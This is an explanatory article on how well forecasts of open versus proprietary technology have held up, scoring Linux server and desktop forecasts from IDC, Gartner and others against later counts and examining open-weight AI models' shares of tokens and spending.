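# Forecasts of open versus proprietary technology: what was predicted, what happened, and what it implies for AI

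## What these forecasts predict and how they can be scored

Forecasts of open versus proprietary technology predict how far freely shared software, and lately freely downloadable AI models, will replace products that a single company controls. Most date from the late 1990s onward, when Linux, an operating system that volunteers and companies develop together, began to run business servers. Market research firms such as Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC) sell forecasts as tables of market shares for a future year. Vendors and enthusiasts also make forecasts, usually with less calculation. The forecasts have covered servers, desktop computers, browsers, smartphones, databases and now AI models.

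People have predicted that open technology would replace proprietary technology. How often they were wrong, and by how much, depends on what "open", "replace" and "share of the market" mean. Each term has been used in several senses, and a forecast can be right under one and badly wrong under another.

### Open, proprietary and displaced

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share its source code, the human-readable text a program is built from. Publishing the code without such a licence does not make software open source. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) lists ten conditions, including that the licence must allow modified versions, require no royalty and permit every field of use, including business. Companies may sell copies of open source software. Proprietary software is software whose owner controls copying, changes and access,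 as Microsoft does with Windows.

AI needs separate terms, open-weight and closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it acquires in training) and run the model, whether or not the developer also releases the data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its owner or a partner.

Many successful products combine open and proprietary technology. Android has an open source core with Google's proprietary services on top, and Google builds its Chrome browser on the open source Chromium project. Red Hat sells software, training and support around Linux. The economist Frank Nagle, quoted in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, sees the same arrangement in firms that run open-weight models for paying customers. A forecast that "open source" will win such a market can't be scored until someone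 decides which layer of the product to count.

Most of these forecasts predict displacement, meaning that use of the incumbent (the product already in place) falls because its users move to the rival. A rival can also grow by finding new uses, in which case the incumbent loses market share but no users. Linux grew in both ways. The Register's *Windows, Linux gain in server sales, but what about 'free'?* (2003) reported that companies shrinking large installations of Unix, an older family of mostly proprietary server systems, tended to choose Linux over Windows. In those cases Linux displaced Unix vendors rather than Microsoft.

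Recent AI figures allow a rough test of whether open models are displacing closed ones. Vercel, whose "gateway" passes developers' requests to many AI models, measures traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), it reported that Google's share of tokens fell from 24.0% to 10.7% in July 2026 while total volume grew 59%. If June's total is 100, Google's volume fell from 24 to about 17, a drop of nearly 30%. Vercel found that most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. This looks like displacement, unless some of those customers began buying from Google directly. Vercel also described demand for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, as "new rather than diverted". Its evidence was that Moonshot's older models lost little traffic, but that doesn't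 show how much traffic K3 took from closed models.

### Five ways to count adoption

Forecasters often use five measures of adoption: units shipped, revenue, installed base (copies in service at a given date), usage (how much work those copies do) and new projects (which technology developers choose when they start one).

A hypothetical market shows how much these measures can differ. Businesses start the year with 5,000 servers, of which 4,000 run a proprietary system and 1,000 run an open source one. They buy 1,000 more and retire none. Of the new servers, 450 come with the proprietary system, at $800 a licence. The other 550 arrive blank, and administrators install the open system from a free download. Businesses buy a $300 support contract for 100 of these. The open system does well on busy web servers, so each of its machines handles three times as many requests as a proprietary one.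 Developers start 200 new applications, 140 of them for the open system.

| Measure | Proprietary system | Open system | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped with the system installed | 450 | 0 | 0% |
| Revenue from licences and support | $360,000 | $30,000 | 8% |
| Installed base at year end | 4,450 | 1,550 | 26% |
| Usage (one proprietary server's requests = 1) | 4,450 | 4,650 | 51% |
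| New projects | 60 | 140 | 70% |

The open system leads in units put into service, with 55% of the new machines, but it trails far behind in revenue and does not appear in counts of factory shipments. A forecast that it would take "half the market" was therefore right if scored by units put into service and wrong by 50 points if scored by factory shipments. The proprietary system's share of the installed base fell from 80% to 74% without any displacement, since all its old machines are still running and it gained 450 new ones.

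Real server statistics had the same gap. *Linux Marketshare*, a post on the blog JoeDog, points out that IDC's server tracker missed Linux servers that had not shipped with Linux, including all of the roughly 150 that the blogger managed. For 2002, IDC counted new paid licences and gave Windows 55.1% and Linux 23.1%. The Register called the number of free installations "virtually untallyable" and noted that Microsoft's figures were inflated, because some of its "sales" were paper transactions by customers who would keep running the older version for years. Sales figures also don't show how long people keep what they buy. LinuxInsider calculated that Apple's 2.9% of a year's desktop licences could mean around 12% of computers in use, if all the buyers were existing owners upgrading every five years.

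Counting use directly is also difficult. Datamation's *Can Linux Adoption Ever be Accurately Gauged?* describes the problems with attempts to do so. Few Linux users registered on the websites that tried to count them. Web traffic statistics relied on unrepresentative sites and classified many Linux machines as "unknown". Some Linux users set their browsers to identify themselves as Windows browsers, because certain sites blocked everything except Internet Explorer. Linux workstations in animation studios were heavily used all day but probably did little web browsing.

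For AI models, the main thing to watch now is the gap between open models' share of tokens and their share of spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026 but took 14% of estimated spending. A closed token therefore cost about 7.8 times as much as an open one on average. The gap was wider on OpenRouter, a similar marketplace. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models processed 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, while closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending. Eastwood reports that from May to September 2025, closed models had close to 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue.

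These platforms cover only a small part of the market. OpenRouter captured roughly 1% of global spending on running AI models in 2025, and Nagle expects its customers to be unusually willing to try open models. Vercel counted only four labs as open-weight in its July figures and valued every request at list price. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who keeps a public dashboard of such data, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

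### Five scores

Only a forecast that names a quantity and a date can be scored. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), a review of old forecasting exercises by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, includes a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which can be checked. It also includes a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which can't be checked because nobody defined "reliable". Forecasts about open technology include both kinds.

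In a hypothetical example of a checkable forecast, an analyst predicts in 2005 that an open product's share of a market's installed base will rise from 1% to 20% in five years. In 2010 its share is 2%.

The share-point error is the forecast share minus the actual share, in percentage points. A positive error means the forecast was too high. For example, a forecast of 20% has an error of +18 if the actual share was 2%.

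The ratio of forecast to actual is 20 / 2 = 10, so the analyst forecast ten times the actual share. The ratio and the share-point error are useful together because each shows something the other misses. A forecast of 90% against an actual 72% is also off by 18 points, but its ratio is only 1.25, a far milder mistake. A forecast of 1% against an actual 0.1% has a ratio of 10 but is off by less than one point, a difference few people would notice.

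A forecast can be scored on rank order, meaning whether it put the competitors in the right sequence. Suppose an analyst predicted that in 2010 an open product would have 20% of the market and a proprietary rival 7%. If the rival got 7% and the open product got 2%, the forecast had them in the wrong order. For a company deciding which system to support, the wrong order can matter more than the size of the error.

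Years late is the year the product reached the forecast level minus the year forecast. If a forecast said the open product would reach 20% in 2010 and it did so in 2017, the score is seven. If the product has never reached that level, the score is a minimum that grows every year. Timing deserves its own score because predicting whether something will happen and predicting when seem to be separate skills. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate.

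The last score divides the forecast's absolute error by that of a naive forecast of "no change". In 2005, the naive forecast for 2010 would have been 1%, which would have missed by one point. The analyst missed by 18 points, so the score is 18 / 1 = 18. A score above 1 means that the client would have done better to assume no change. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* (Morlidge, 2013) applied this test to product-level sales forecasts at two companies, covering 124 products at one and 880 at the other. At each company, the forecasts for about a quarter of the products did worse than no change.

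The naive forecast of no change is easier to beat when a share is moving fast. Open-weight models had 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025. Someone who then forecast 50% for late November 2026 would have missed the actual 78% by 28 points, but the naive forecast would have missed by 47. A ratio above 1 means that a forecast was less accurate than predicting no change, but the forecaster may still have been right about the direction. The analyst in the invented case, for example, correctly predicted that the product's share would rise, and it doubled.

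Ratios can also be infinite or undefined. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) showed that this happens to commonly used error measures in quite ordinary situations. Here it happens when the actual share is zero, or when the share did not change and the naive error is therefore zero. The error in share points can still be calculated in both cases. None of these scores reflects confidence. An analyst who thought 20% was an outside chance and one who was sure of it get the same score, and Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters seldom say how confident they are.

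### How good the record is

The "actual" figure used to score a forecast is usually another estimate. *Deciphering Linux Support* (Galli, 2001) gives two figures for Linux on servers in 2000. Gartner Dataquest had it on 8.6% of new servers shipped in the third quarter, while IDC's preliminary count for the year gave it 27% of the market. A forecast of 20% for that year would have been 11 points too high by Gartner's count and 7 too low by IDC's. For the third quarter of 2010, according to Asymco's *20% vs 33% for "Others"*, Gartner counted 417 million phones sold and IDC 340.5 million. Both counted about 81 million smartphones, so smartphones were either 19% or 24% of the market. Fortune's *Gartner and IDC issue dubious mobile phone sales numbers* (2012) pointed out that only three of the manufacturers in Gartner's table had released sales data, though the table gave sales to the nearest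 hundred units.

Firms also revise their past figures. Vercel warns that it may restate earlier months when its methods change, which can make a forecast look better or worse even if adoption hasn't changed. The fairest check uses the same firm's count of the same measure, as first published.

Full forecasts can be hard to find because research firms sell their reports to clients, and the public sees only a press release, a news story or a short abstract. These public versions tend to leave out definitions, assumptions and ranges of uncertainty. Gartner still works this way. It published a two-sentence summary of *Track the Surge of Open-Weight AI Models and Other Key Developments* (2026) and kept the rest for subscribers.

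The forecasts that get published are probably the more dramatic ones. In *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*, Bennett, Geoum and Laster model economic forecasters whose pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the publicity that a correct call brings their employer. In their model, the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity end up furthest from the consensus, even when everyone has the same information. Technology analysts are a different profession, but they seem to face a similar incentive. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to argue that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who habitually predict extremes are the most likely to get one right.

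Selective coverage can greatly distort the average error. If 90 of 100 forecasts missed by 3 points and 10 striking ones missed by 18, the true average miss would be 4.5 points. But if newspapers covered all ten striking forecasts and only ten of the others, a researcher working from the archives would find an average of 10.5. Nobody knows the real proportions for open technology, so the surviving forecasts can illustrate how people went wrong but can't supply a true error rate. They may also make forecasters look too accurate, because companies like to reprint their successes. Open Philanthropy noticed similar selectivity in arguments about long-range forecasting, where people who think it works list the successes and people who doubt it list the failures.

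Parties with a stake in the outcome have been involved in these forecasts from the start. Microsoft helped to pay for the Gartner Dataquest study that produced the 8.6% figure, then cited it as proof that enthusiasm for Linux was overblown. Vercel and OpenRouter make money from developers who switch between models. The critics have interests too. In *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, Campbell (2015) mocked the failed phone forecasts of Gartner and IDC and complained of never having seen a track record from either. Campbell also claimed 94.2% accuracy over 120 predictions for Campbell's own rival firm, Nucleus Research, but the post gives neither the predictions nor the criteria for counting one as correct.

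## Linux server forecasts, 1999 to 2011

IDC published its first forecast for Linux in March 1999. Until then it had counted Linux under "other". *IDC: Linux likely to lead OS growth through 2003* (Weil, 1999) reported that IDC expected commercial shipments of Linux to grow 25% a year through 2003, against 12% for all other server systems combined. At that rate, Linux shipments would multiply by about 2.4 in four years.

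Linux grew much faster than that in the first year. About 1.35 million copies of Linux for servers sold in 1999, nearly twice as many as in 1998 and a quarter of all server operating systems sold, according to Shankland (2000), in *CNET News.com: Linux sales surge past competitors*. Linux had passed both Unix and NetWare, Novell's system for sharing files and printers, and now trailed only Microsoft's Windows NT. IDC had expected it to reach second place in 2002 or 2003 (Webster, 2000, *WideOpenNews: IDC: Linux Servers Red Hot*), three or four years later than it did. IDC attributed much of the growth to the web. Internet-related applications accounted for more than 40% of spending on Linux servers, and companies were building websites quickly in 1999.

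Dataquest, a research firm owned by Gartner, expected even less of Linux than IDC had. ESJ's *Dataquest Forecasts Linux Servers over Traditional Servers* reports its August 1999 forecast that Linux would have 8.1% of shipments of "traditional" servers in 2003, or 450,000 machines, and 3.4% of the revenue. Dataquest expected Linux to do better in server appliances, which are machines sold ready to do one job, with 14% of shipments. Its analyst Kimball Brown thought much of the hype would fade once Microsoft had released Windows 2000 Server and a first package of fixes for it.

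IDC later counted Linux on 15.6% of the servers shipped in 2003, as eWeek's *IDC Sees Double-Digit Growth Continuing for Linux* reported. Dataquest's forecast was 7.5 points lower, or about half that share. But the two firms may have defined "server" differently. Dataquest's percentages imply sales of about 7.9 million appliances in 2003, on top of 5.6 million traditional servers. IDC's total for that year, in Network Computing's *Server Market Posts Growth, Again; Linux Also Rises* (2004), was 5.3 million servers. Either IDC left out most appliances or far fewer were sold than Dataquest forecast.

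### Forecasts rise and sales stall

After the surprise of 1999, IDC raised its forecast. In July 2000 it predicted that Linux server shipments would grow from 1.3 million in 1999 to 4.7 million in 2004, more than 28% a year, according to Slepner's *IDC Expects Strong Shipment Growth, Flat Revenues in Server OS Market*. It expected Microsoft to still be ahead in 2004, with 5.7 million. The Register's *Linux server growth threatens MS revenue supply* (2000) noted that on this trend Linux could take the lead in 2005 or 2006.

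Sales then stopped growing. An IDC white paper estimated that new Linux server licences grew by 0.9% in 2001. *IDC: Windows Dominates Server Market* (Bekker, 2003) reported that Linux had 23.1% of the 5.7 million paid licences in 2002. That is about 1.32 million copies, slightly fewer than in 1999.

The 2002 count allows a check on the July 2000 forecast partway through. Steady growth from 1.3 million to 4.7 million copies would have taken Linux to about 2.8 million in 2002, more than twice the actual number. Some of that error arose because IDC had expected the whole market to grow by almost 17% a year, which would have meant about 8.8 million licences in 2002 instead of 5.7 million. Comparing market shares removes this part of the error. IDC's growth rates implied a Linux share of about 32% in 2002, nine points too high. Linux had 24.6% in 1999, according to IDC figures that IBM reproduced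 in a presentation, so a forecast of no change would have missed by only 1.5 points.

The stall has several plausible causes. An economic downturn began in 2001. Windows 2000 also sold well, as Brown had expected, and Microsoft's share of server licences rose from 41% in 2000 to 50.5% in 2001. Some users may also have switched from boxed copies to free downloads, which would look like lost sales in a count of paid licences.

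IDC's revenue forecast, by contrast, was too low. In July 2000 it expected Linux server systems to bring in barely more than $85 million in 2004, which IDC's Dan Kusnetzky compared to "a speck of sand on an ocean beach". But The Register later reported that, according to IDC, Linux revenue had fallen 5% to $80 million in 2001. The later figure may include desktop copies. Even so, Linux revenue had probably come close to the 2004 forecast three years early, while shipments fell far behind theirs. IDC next forecast revenue of $280 million by 2006.

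Gartner raised its forecasts too. In a report excerpted in Linux Today's *CNET News.com/Gartner: Gartner Surveys Enterprise Operating Systems*, it increased its Linux projections for 2003 and 2004 by an average of 25%, citing new commitments from vendors. It expected Linux revenue in 2005 to approach 20% of Unix's and 17% of Windows's. These numbers were too low. Pai's *Server Marketshare from Enck and Claunch at Gartner* (2007) reports that two Gartner analysts, speaking at a Gartner conference, gave that year's server revenue as $19 billion for Windows, $16 billion for Unix and $8.6 billion for Linux. That put Linux at 54% of Unix and 45% of Windows, and two extra years of growth are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Gartner's ratios did correctly imply that Windows would be ahead of Unix in 2005. eWeek's *Windows Finally Beats Unix, But Linux Is Coming on Strong* (2006) reported that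 Windows passed Unix that year by IDC's count.

Gartner's best-known forecast of the period is harder to score because there seems to be no comparable count for 2005. In 2001 Gartner predicted that Linux deployments worldwide would rise from 2.4 million to 9.1 million by 2005, according to The Register's *No one's using Linux, claims Microsoft*. The forecast came from the same study as the 8.6% market share that Microsoft had publicised. A deployment is any working installation, whether or not anyone paid for it. To reach 9.1 million, deployments had to grow by nearly 1.7 million a year. Vendors sold about 1.3 million paid copies in 2002 and, on IDC's figures, roughly 830,000 Linux servers in 2003. Gartner could have been right only if free copies and reused machines made up the difference, or if sales rose steeply afterwards.

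Linux server sales were growing fast again by 2004, and IDC raised its forecasts. In June it predicted that Linux would have about 29% of server shipments in 2008 and Windows 60%, according to ADTmag's *IDC sees server growth with Linux at one-third share in 2008* (2004). Another IDC forecast put Linux at 25.7%, and a study IDC did for a Linux consortium that December put it at 28%. But on ordinary PC-type (x86) hardware, growth in Linux server shipments fell from about 45% in 2003 to less than 10% in 2006, when Linux was losing share to Windows, according to eWeek's *Is Linux Really Losing Market Share to Windows?* (2007). In the second quarter of 2011, Windows had 71% of server shipments, according to IDC figures in MC Press Online's *Worldwide Server Market Revenues Increase Nearly 18 Percent in Second Quarter*. That left 29% for Linux, Unix, mainframes and everything else combined, so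 Linux was still below the 29% IDC had predicted for 2008.

### Gartner's 2006 forecast for 2011

In September 2006 the Gartner analyst George Weiss told a conference that Linux would not do irreparable damage to Windows on servers over the next five years. According to *Gartner: Linux Not About to Do Damage to Windows* (Galli, 2006), the forecast behind this was that in 2011 Windows would bring in $22.5 billion, Unix $15.9 billion and Linux about $12 billion, up from $8.3 billion in 2006.

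Galli described these sums as "server operating system revenue", but they are the value of the servers sold with each system, hardware included. IDC's 2006 forecast for revenue from Linux software alone was $280 million, about a thirtieth of Weiss's $8.3 billion. Weiss told a reporter a little later that Linux servers were $8.3 billion of a $53.6 billion server market and would be $12.4 billion of a $57.5 billion market by 2011. LinuxLookup's *The Unrelenting Enterprise Linux Charge* repeated these figures.

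That makes the forecast comparable with IDC's server tracker, which also covers the whole machine, including the cabinet, processors and operating system. However, IDC counts what manufacturers receive, while Gartner counts what customers pay. This had little effect on the total in the second quarter of 2011, when both firms' figures came to $13.2 billion (Prickett Morgan, 2011, *Second Quarter Server Sales Humming Right Along*).

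IDC's quarterly figures for 2011 add up to the following. The first- and third-quarter figures come from Prickett Morgan's *Midrange Server Sales Spike Big Time in Q1* and *Windows, Linux Big Server Sellers In Q3*, the second-quarter figures from MC Press Online, and the fourth-quarter and full-year figures from Circuits Assembly. Because IDC rounded each quarterly figure, the sums could be off by up to $0.2 billion.

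| Servers sold with | Forecast for 2011 | IDC's count | Forecast / actual | Forecast share | Actual share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | $22.5bn | $24.5bn | 0.92 | 39.1% | 46.8% | −7.7 |
| Unix | $15.9bn | $11.5bn | 1.38 | 27.7% | 22.0% | +5.7 |
| Linux | $12.4bn | $9.6bn | 1.29 | 21.6% | 18.4% | +3.2 |
| All servers | $57.5bn | $52.3bn | 1.10 | | | |

Weiss ranked the three systems correctly and was right that Windows would not be hurt. Windows did better than forecast, while Linux and Unix both fell well short. The 2008–2009 recession explains some of this, because it left the whole market smaller than Gartner had expected, but the errors in share remain after allowing for that. The error for Unix would probably be larger if measured against Gartner's own figures. Gartner put Unix servers at $2.62 billion in the second quarter of 2011, while IDC put them at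 $2.9 billion.

Gartner's Linux forecast was less accurate than assuming no change. Linux had 15.5% of server revenue in 2006 on Gartner's numbers. A forecast that it would keep that share would have missed the 2011 figure by 2.9 percentage points, slightly less than Gartner's 3.2. In dollars, Gartner missed by $2.8 billion, while a no-change forecast would have missed by $1.3 billion. Fujitsu's K computer, a Linux supercomputer built for the Japanese government, also raised the actual figure for Linux. It helped push Linux revenue up 47.5% in the second quarter of 2011. Gartner's Windows forecast was much more useful. It was $2 billion too low, while Gartner's own 2007 figure for Windows, carried forward unchanged, would have been $5.5 billion too low.

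Weiss was right about the order of the three systems, but it changed soon afterward. In the first quarter of 2012, IDC put Linux at 20.7% of server revenue and Unix at 18.3%, according to Campus Technology's *Linux Leads Server Growth* (2012).

### What the shipment counts missed

All these scores depend on counts of machines or licences that vendors sold. Those counts left out copies of Linux that companies installed themselves, which was how Linux had historically got into companies, as Practical Technology's *Linux servers keep growing, Windows & Unix keep shrinking* observed. If an administrator wiped a retired Windows server and reused it for Linux, it still counted as one Windows sale and no Linux sale.

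Supercomputers show how large the gap between shipments and use could be. Gartner put shipments of Linux supercomputers in 2001 at zero, yet many scientific laboratories were already running Linux on clusters their staff had built from ordinary computers. Shipment figures missed these clusters because nobody had shipped them as supercomputers. According to Linux Today's *Infoworld: Linux captured 25 percent of server OS market in '99*, Kusnetzky conceded that IDC was finding it "increasingly difficult" to measure Linux with the techniques it used for other products.

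Linux's share was higher when measured by websites than by paid licences. It had about 25% of paid server licences in 1999. In June 2000 the survey firm Netcraft found it running 30% of all public websites, more than any other system, according to a Red Hat press release.

The missing copies affect growth rates as well as levels. Once IBM, HP and Dell sold servers with Linux preinstalled, customers who had been installing it themselves could buy those instead. The tracker counted these purchases as new Linux servers, though the customers were using no more Linux than before. Some of the fast growth of 2003 and 2004 may have come from this switch, which would help explain why the growth did not last.

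Virtualisation made the counts even harder to interpret. IDC said that about 20% of the servers shipped in the second quarter of 2011 had a hypervisor, which is software that lets one physical server run several operating systems at once. The tracker sorts servers by their primary operating system, so the entire price of a machine sold with Windows would count towards Windows even if it went on to host a dozen copies of Linux, and vice versa.

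Cloud companies caused the largest gap. The biggest design their own servers or buy directly from contract manufacturers, the firms that build hardware for better-known brands, and they install the operating system themselves. Gartner (2017) attributed part of that year's growth in server sales to this "self-build" segment. IDC now calls such sales "ODM Direct", for original design manufacturer. They came to $89.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 53.9% of all server revenue, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). IDC's press releases for 2011 had no such category and grouped every maker outside the top handful under "others".

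The trackers now count these machines, but IDC's 2026 release split revenue by processor, accelerator chip, region and company, not by operating system. Scoring a new version of Weiss's forecast would require another measure.

### Who lost ground to Linux

Between 1998 and 2002, Linux and Windows both gained share from older systems. The table uses IDC's shares of new server licences from the IBM presentation and Bekker's report, and the numbers of copies are calculated from those shares.

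| System | 1998 share | 1998 copies | 2002 share | 2002 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 38.3% | 1.69m | 55.1% | 3.14m |
| Linux | 15.8% | 0.70m | 23.1% | 1.32m |
| NetWare | 22.8% | 1.00m | 9.9% | 0.56m |
| Unix | 18.8% | 0.83m | 11.0% | 0.63m |
| Other | 4.3% | 0.19m | 1.0% | 0.06m |

NetWare and Unix sold fewer copies in 2002 than in 1998, although the market had grown by 1.3 million copies. This suggests that Linux and Windows displaced some NetWare and Unix sales as well as growing through new uses. Windows sales grew by more than twice as many copies as Linux sales over the same period.

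The shares alone don't show which customers moved to which system. NetWare lost the most copies, but it was mainly used for office file sharing, which Windows also handled. The evidence suggests that Linux gained mainly from Unix. In InternetNews' *Microsoft's Server OS Market Growing*, IDC's Al Gillen said that Linux had been taking business from low-end Unix and also from low-end Windows. IDC's *Choosing Linux as a Strategic Platform* said that Linux had done best at companies that already ran Unix, where it replaced Unix servers and took growth that would otherwise have gone to Unix. Because Linux works much like Unix, these companies could move to cheaper machines while keeping their administrators and much of their software.

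Those cheaper machines make displacement hard to see in revenue figures. By Gartner's count, customers bought 44,177 Unix servers for $2.62 billion in the second quarter of 2011, about $59,000 each, and 2.28 million x86 servers for $8.7 billion, about $3,800 each. If a company replaced one average Unix server with four average x86 servers running Linux, Unix server revenue would fall by about $59,000 and Linux server revenue would rise by only about $15,000, even though Linux had taken over all the work.

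The totals fit this pattern. From the first quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2011, Unix server revenue fell from $4.0 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter, while Linux rose only from $1.8 billion to $2.0 billion and Windows from $5.1 billion to $5.8 billion. Prickett Morgan cited the move to cheaper hardware as one reason Unix and Linux combined were unlikely ever to catch Windows again. A successful open system can shrink the revenue of the market it wins, and a forecast of its revenue will then be too high even if the forecaster is right about how many users switch. This may have affected Gartner's 2006 forecast, which was too high for both Linux and Unix. If Gartner had misjudged only how quickly customers would move from one to the other, its forecast would probably have been too high for one and too low for the other.

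Gartner did foresee the end of Unix. In a later note, it advised corporate buyers to give Unix no more than 20% of their budget for purchases from about 2017 onwards. It expected the use of Windows or Linux on x86 clusters for large companies' critical databases and business software to grow from 10% in 2005 to 80% in 2017. In the second quarter of 2017, Unix server revenue was a quarter lower than a year earlier.

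### Linux on servers today

The best first-hand figure for public clouds comes from Microsoft, which sells Windows Server and so has little reason to exaggerate Linux's success. Microsoft reported in *From open source to agentic systems* (2026) that more than two-thirds of the processor cores customers use on Azure, its cloud service, run Linux. In August 2025 it put the figure at 66%. Microsoft also runs Microsoft 365 and the code-hosting site GitHub on Linux, and these customer figures presumably exclude both.

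Ten years earlier the position was reversed, with Linux running on a third of Azure's virtual machines in June 2016, up from a quarter a year before, according to *One-third of Azure virtual machines now run Linux* (Bhartiya, 2016). The two series aren't exactly comparable, because a virtual machine can have one core or a hundred, but Linux's share clearly rose. Its share is probably higher across public clouds as a whole, because companies already committed to Microsoft's products have the most reason to choose Azure.

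In July 2026, the survey firm W3Techs found Linux on 61.7% of the websites whose operating system it could identify (*Usage statistics of Linux for websites*, 2026). Unix and Unix-like systems, including Linux, ran 91.9%. Some of the 30-point difference may be Linux machines that W3Techs could not identify as Linux. Windows and everything else ran the remaining 8%. The survey covers only websites, so it leaves out servers used for other purposes and company servers behind a firewall.

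In 2000, The Register suggested that Linux might lead in licences sold by 2005 or 2006. Windows was still far ahead in server shipments in 2011. On Azure, Linux's share passed half some time between 2016 and 2025. If that counts as taking the lead, it happened at least ten years later than suggested.

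## Desktop Linux forecasts, 2003 to today

Linux's growth on servers led companies to ask whether it could run their office PCs too. In August 2003, Siemens Business Services, the IT consulting arm of the German engineering group, forecast that Linux would have 20% of the desktop computers in large companies within five years (Gulker, *Global IT firm predicts Linux will have 20% desktop market share*). It also expected Linux to become the world's second most installed desktop system.

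The forecast came from tests with secretaries and managers rather than IT staff. Duncan McNutt, who ran them, concluded that these workers needed two days of training, one for the Linux desktop and one for the office programs, the same amount companies usually budgeted for a new version of Windows and Microsoft Office. McNutt also expected Linux to save large companies 80% of licence fees, 50% of hardware costs and 20% to 30% of administration costs. The hardware figure was too generous, because his example of a PC lasting three years instead of two cuts the yearly cost of buying PCs by only a third.

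Even if every other number was right, the tests showed only that office workers could use Linux and that their employers might save money. Siemens's forecast of 20% of desktops also depended on four things the tests didn't measure: large companies had to consider Linux seriously, their essential programs had to run on it, their managers had to approve the move, and they had to convert their PCs before 2008. If two-thirds of the remaining companies met each condition in turn, and those that met all four converted every PC, Linux would get about 20%. If half met each condition, it would get 6%, and if a third did, just over 1%.

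Siemens had some evidence of demand. Customers were complaining about Microsoft's prices, and the company was about to install 7,000 Linux desktops at a large financial institution, with 27,000 more to follow if that went well. It would take about 30 conversions of 34,000 desktops each to reach a million. Siemens stood to earn fees from any company that switched.

The web analytics firm Net Applications found Linux on 0.79% of desktops in June 2008 (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008, *Mac climbs to record 7.95% share in Net Applications survey*). The survey covered home users as well as companies, but even if large companies had used Linux at five times the general rate, Siemens's forecast would still have been five times too high. The forecast was also wrong about rank, because Apple was second, with ten times Linux's share.

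### IDC's study for a Linux consortium

In December 2004 IDC presented a much larger study to the Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), a consortium that promoted Linux and had paid part of the cost. IDC's slides, *The Linux Marketplace* (2004), forecast that 17 million PCs would ship with Linux or move to it in 2008, and that Linux would have more than 28% of "server shipments and redeployments" that year. A redeployment is an existing machine that its owner wipes and sets up again with Linux.

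IDC's usual counts covered only new servers sold with Linux as their main system. For OSDL, it added new servers that ran Linux as a second system, old servers redeployed to Linux, and new and redeployed PCs. The first two additions made the installed base of Linux servers 41% larger for 2003 and 26% larger for 2008 than in IDC's existing forecasts.

The effect on market share was smaller. Datamation reported that the same study put Linux at 25.7% of servers shipped in 2008, or 28% with redeployments included. About three old servers redeployed to Linux for every 100 new servers shipped would account for the difference.

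There was a good case for the wider count, because the usual figures missed the copies of Linux that companies installed themselves. IDC was also careful in places. For example, it counted only a proportionate share of a server as Linux when the server ran two operating systems.

But the extra categories only added to the Linux total. Bill Weinberg of OSDL told a reporter that the opposite also happened in places like China, where some consumers bought PCs with Linux and replaced it with pirated Windows. A count of Linux PCs shipped includes those machines. IDC expected Linux to have a higher share of PCs in Asia-Pacific than in the Americas, so some of the strongest demand in its forecast may have come from people who wanted a cheap PC without paying for Windows.

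A sponsor can influence a result like this by deciding what to count, without altering the data. The 8.6% share in the study Microsoft helped fund covered only new servers shipped with Linux. OSDL paid for a count that was meant to include Linux everywhere else as well. Weinberg said the result was "more impressive than we thought".

The study's best-known number, a Linux "marketplace" worth $35.7 billion in 2008, depended even more on definitions. It included about $10 billion of PC hardware and more than $14 billion of packaged software that ran on Linux, such as databases. Little of the money would go to companies that sold Linux itself.

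The PC forecast is hard to check because there seems to be no later count that uses IDC's definition, but web surveys allow a rough comparison. If about a billion PCs were in use in 2008, Net Applications' 0.79% share for Linux implies 8 million machines. IDC had forecast twice that many new and redeployed Linux PCs for that year alone, and its growth rate of 30% a year implies a total of about 58 million from 2003 to 2008. Some of the difference may be shop tills and other PCs rarely used to browse the web, and some machines had probably been switched to Windows. It is also likely that far fewer Linux PCs shipped than IDC expected.

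### From "credible threat" to dominance by 2014

Forrester, another research firm, called Linux a credible threat to Windows on company desktops in November 2007. *Forrester Calls Desktop Linux a Credible Threat to Windows* (Galli, 2007) reported that Forrester analyst Benjamin Gray expected Linux to grow over the next year, based on the number of clients asking about it. Inquiries are weak evidence of future use, since companies that ask about Linux may only want a better price from Microsoft. Forrester gave no figure for Linux, so only the direction of its forecast can be checked. Net Applications put Linux's share at 0.81% in September 2007 and 0.79% the following June, so there was no sign of growth in the general market.

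The same report forecast that at least a quarter of company PCs in North America and Europe would run Windows Vista, then Microsoft's newest operating system, in 2008. Of the 1,001 hardware decision-makers Forrester had surveyed, only 32% expected their companies to have begun installing Vista by the end of that year. Those companies would have had to convert more than three-quarters of their PCs almost immediately for Vista to reach a quarter of the total. Like Siemens, Gray had treated companies' interest as if it were completed adoption.

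A month earlier, Maguire (2007) had pointed out in the Datamation article *Desktop Stats* that Linux's share had more than doubled in nine months, from 0.37% to 0.81%. Maguire concluded that Linux would be the dominant system by 2014 if it kept growing at that rate.

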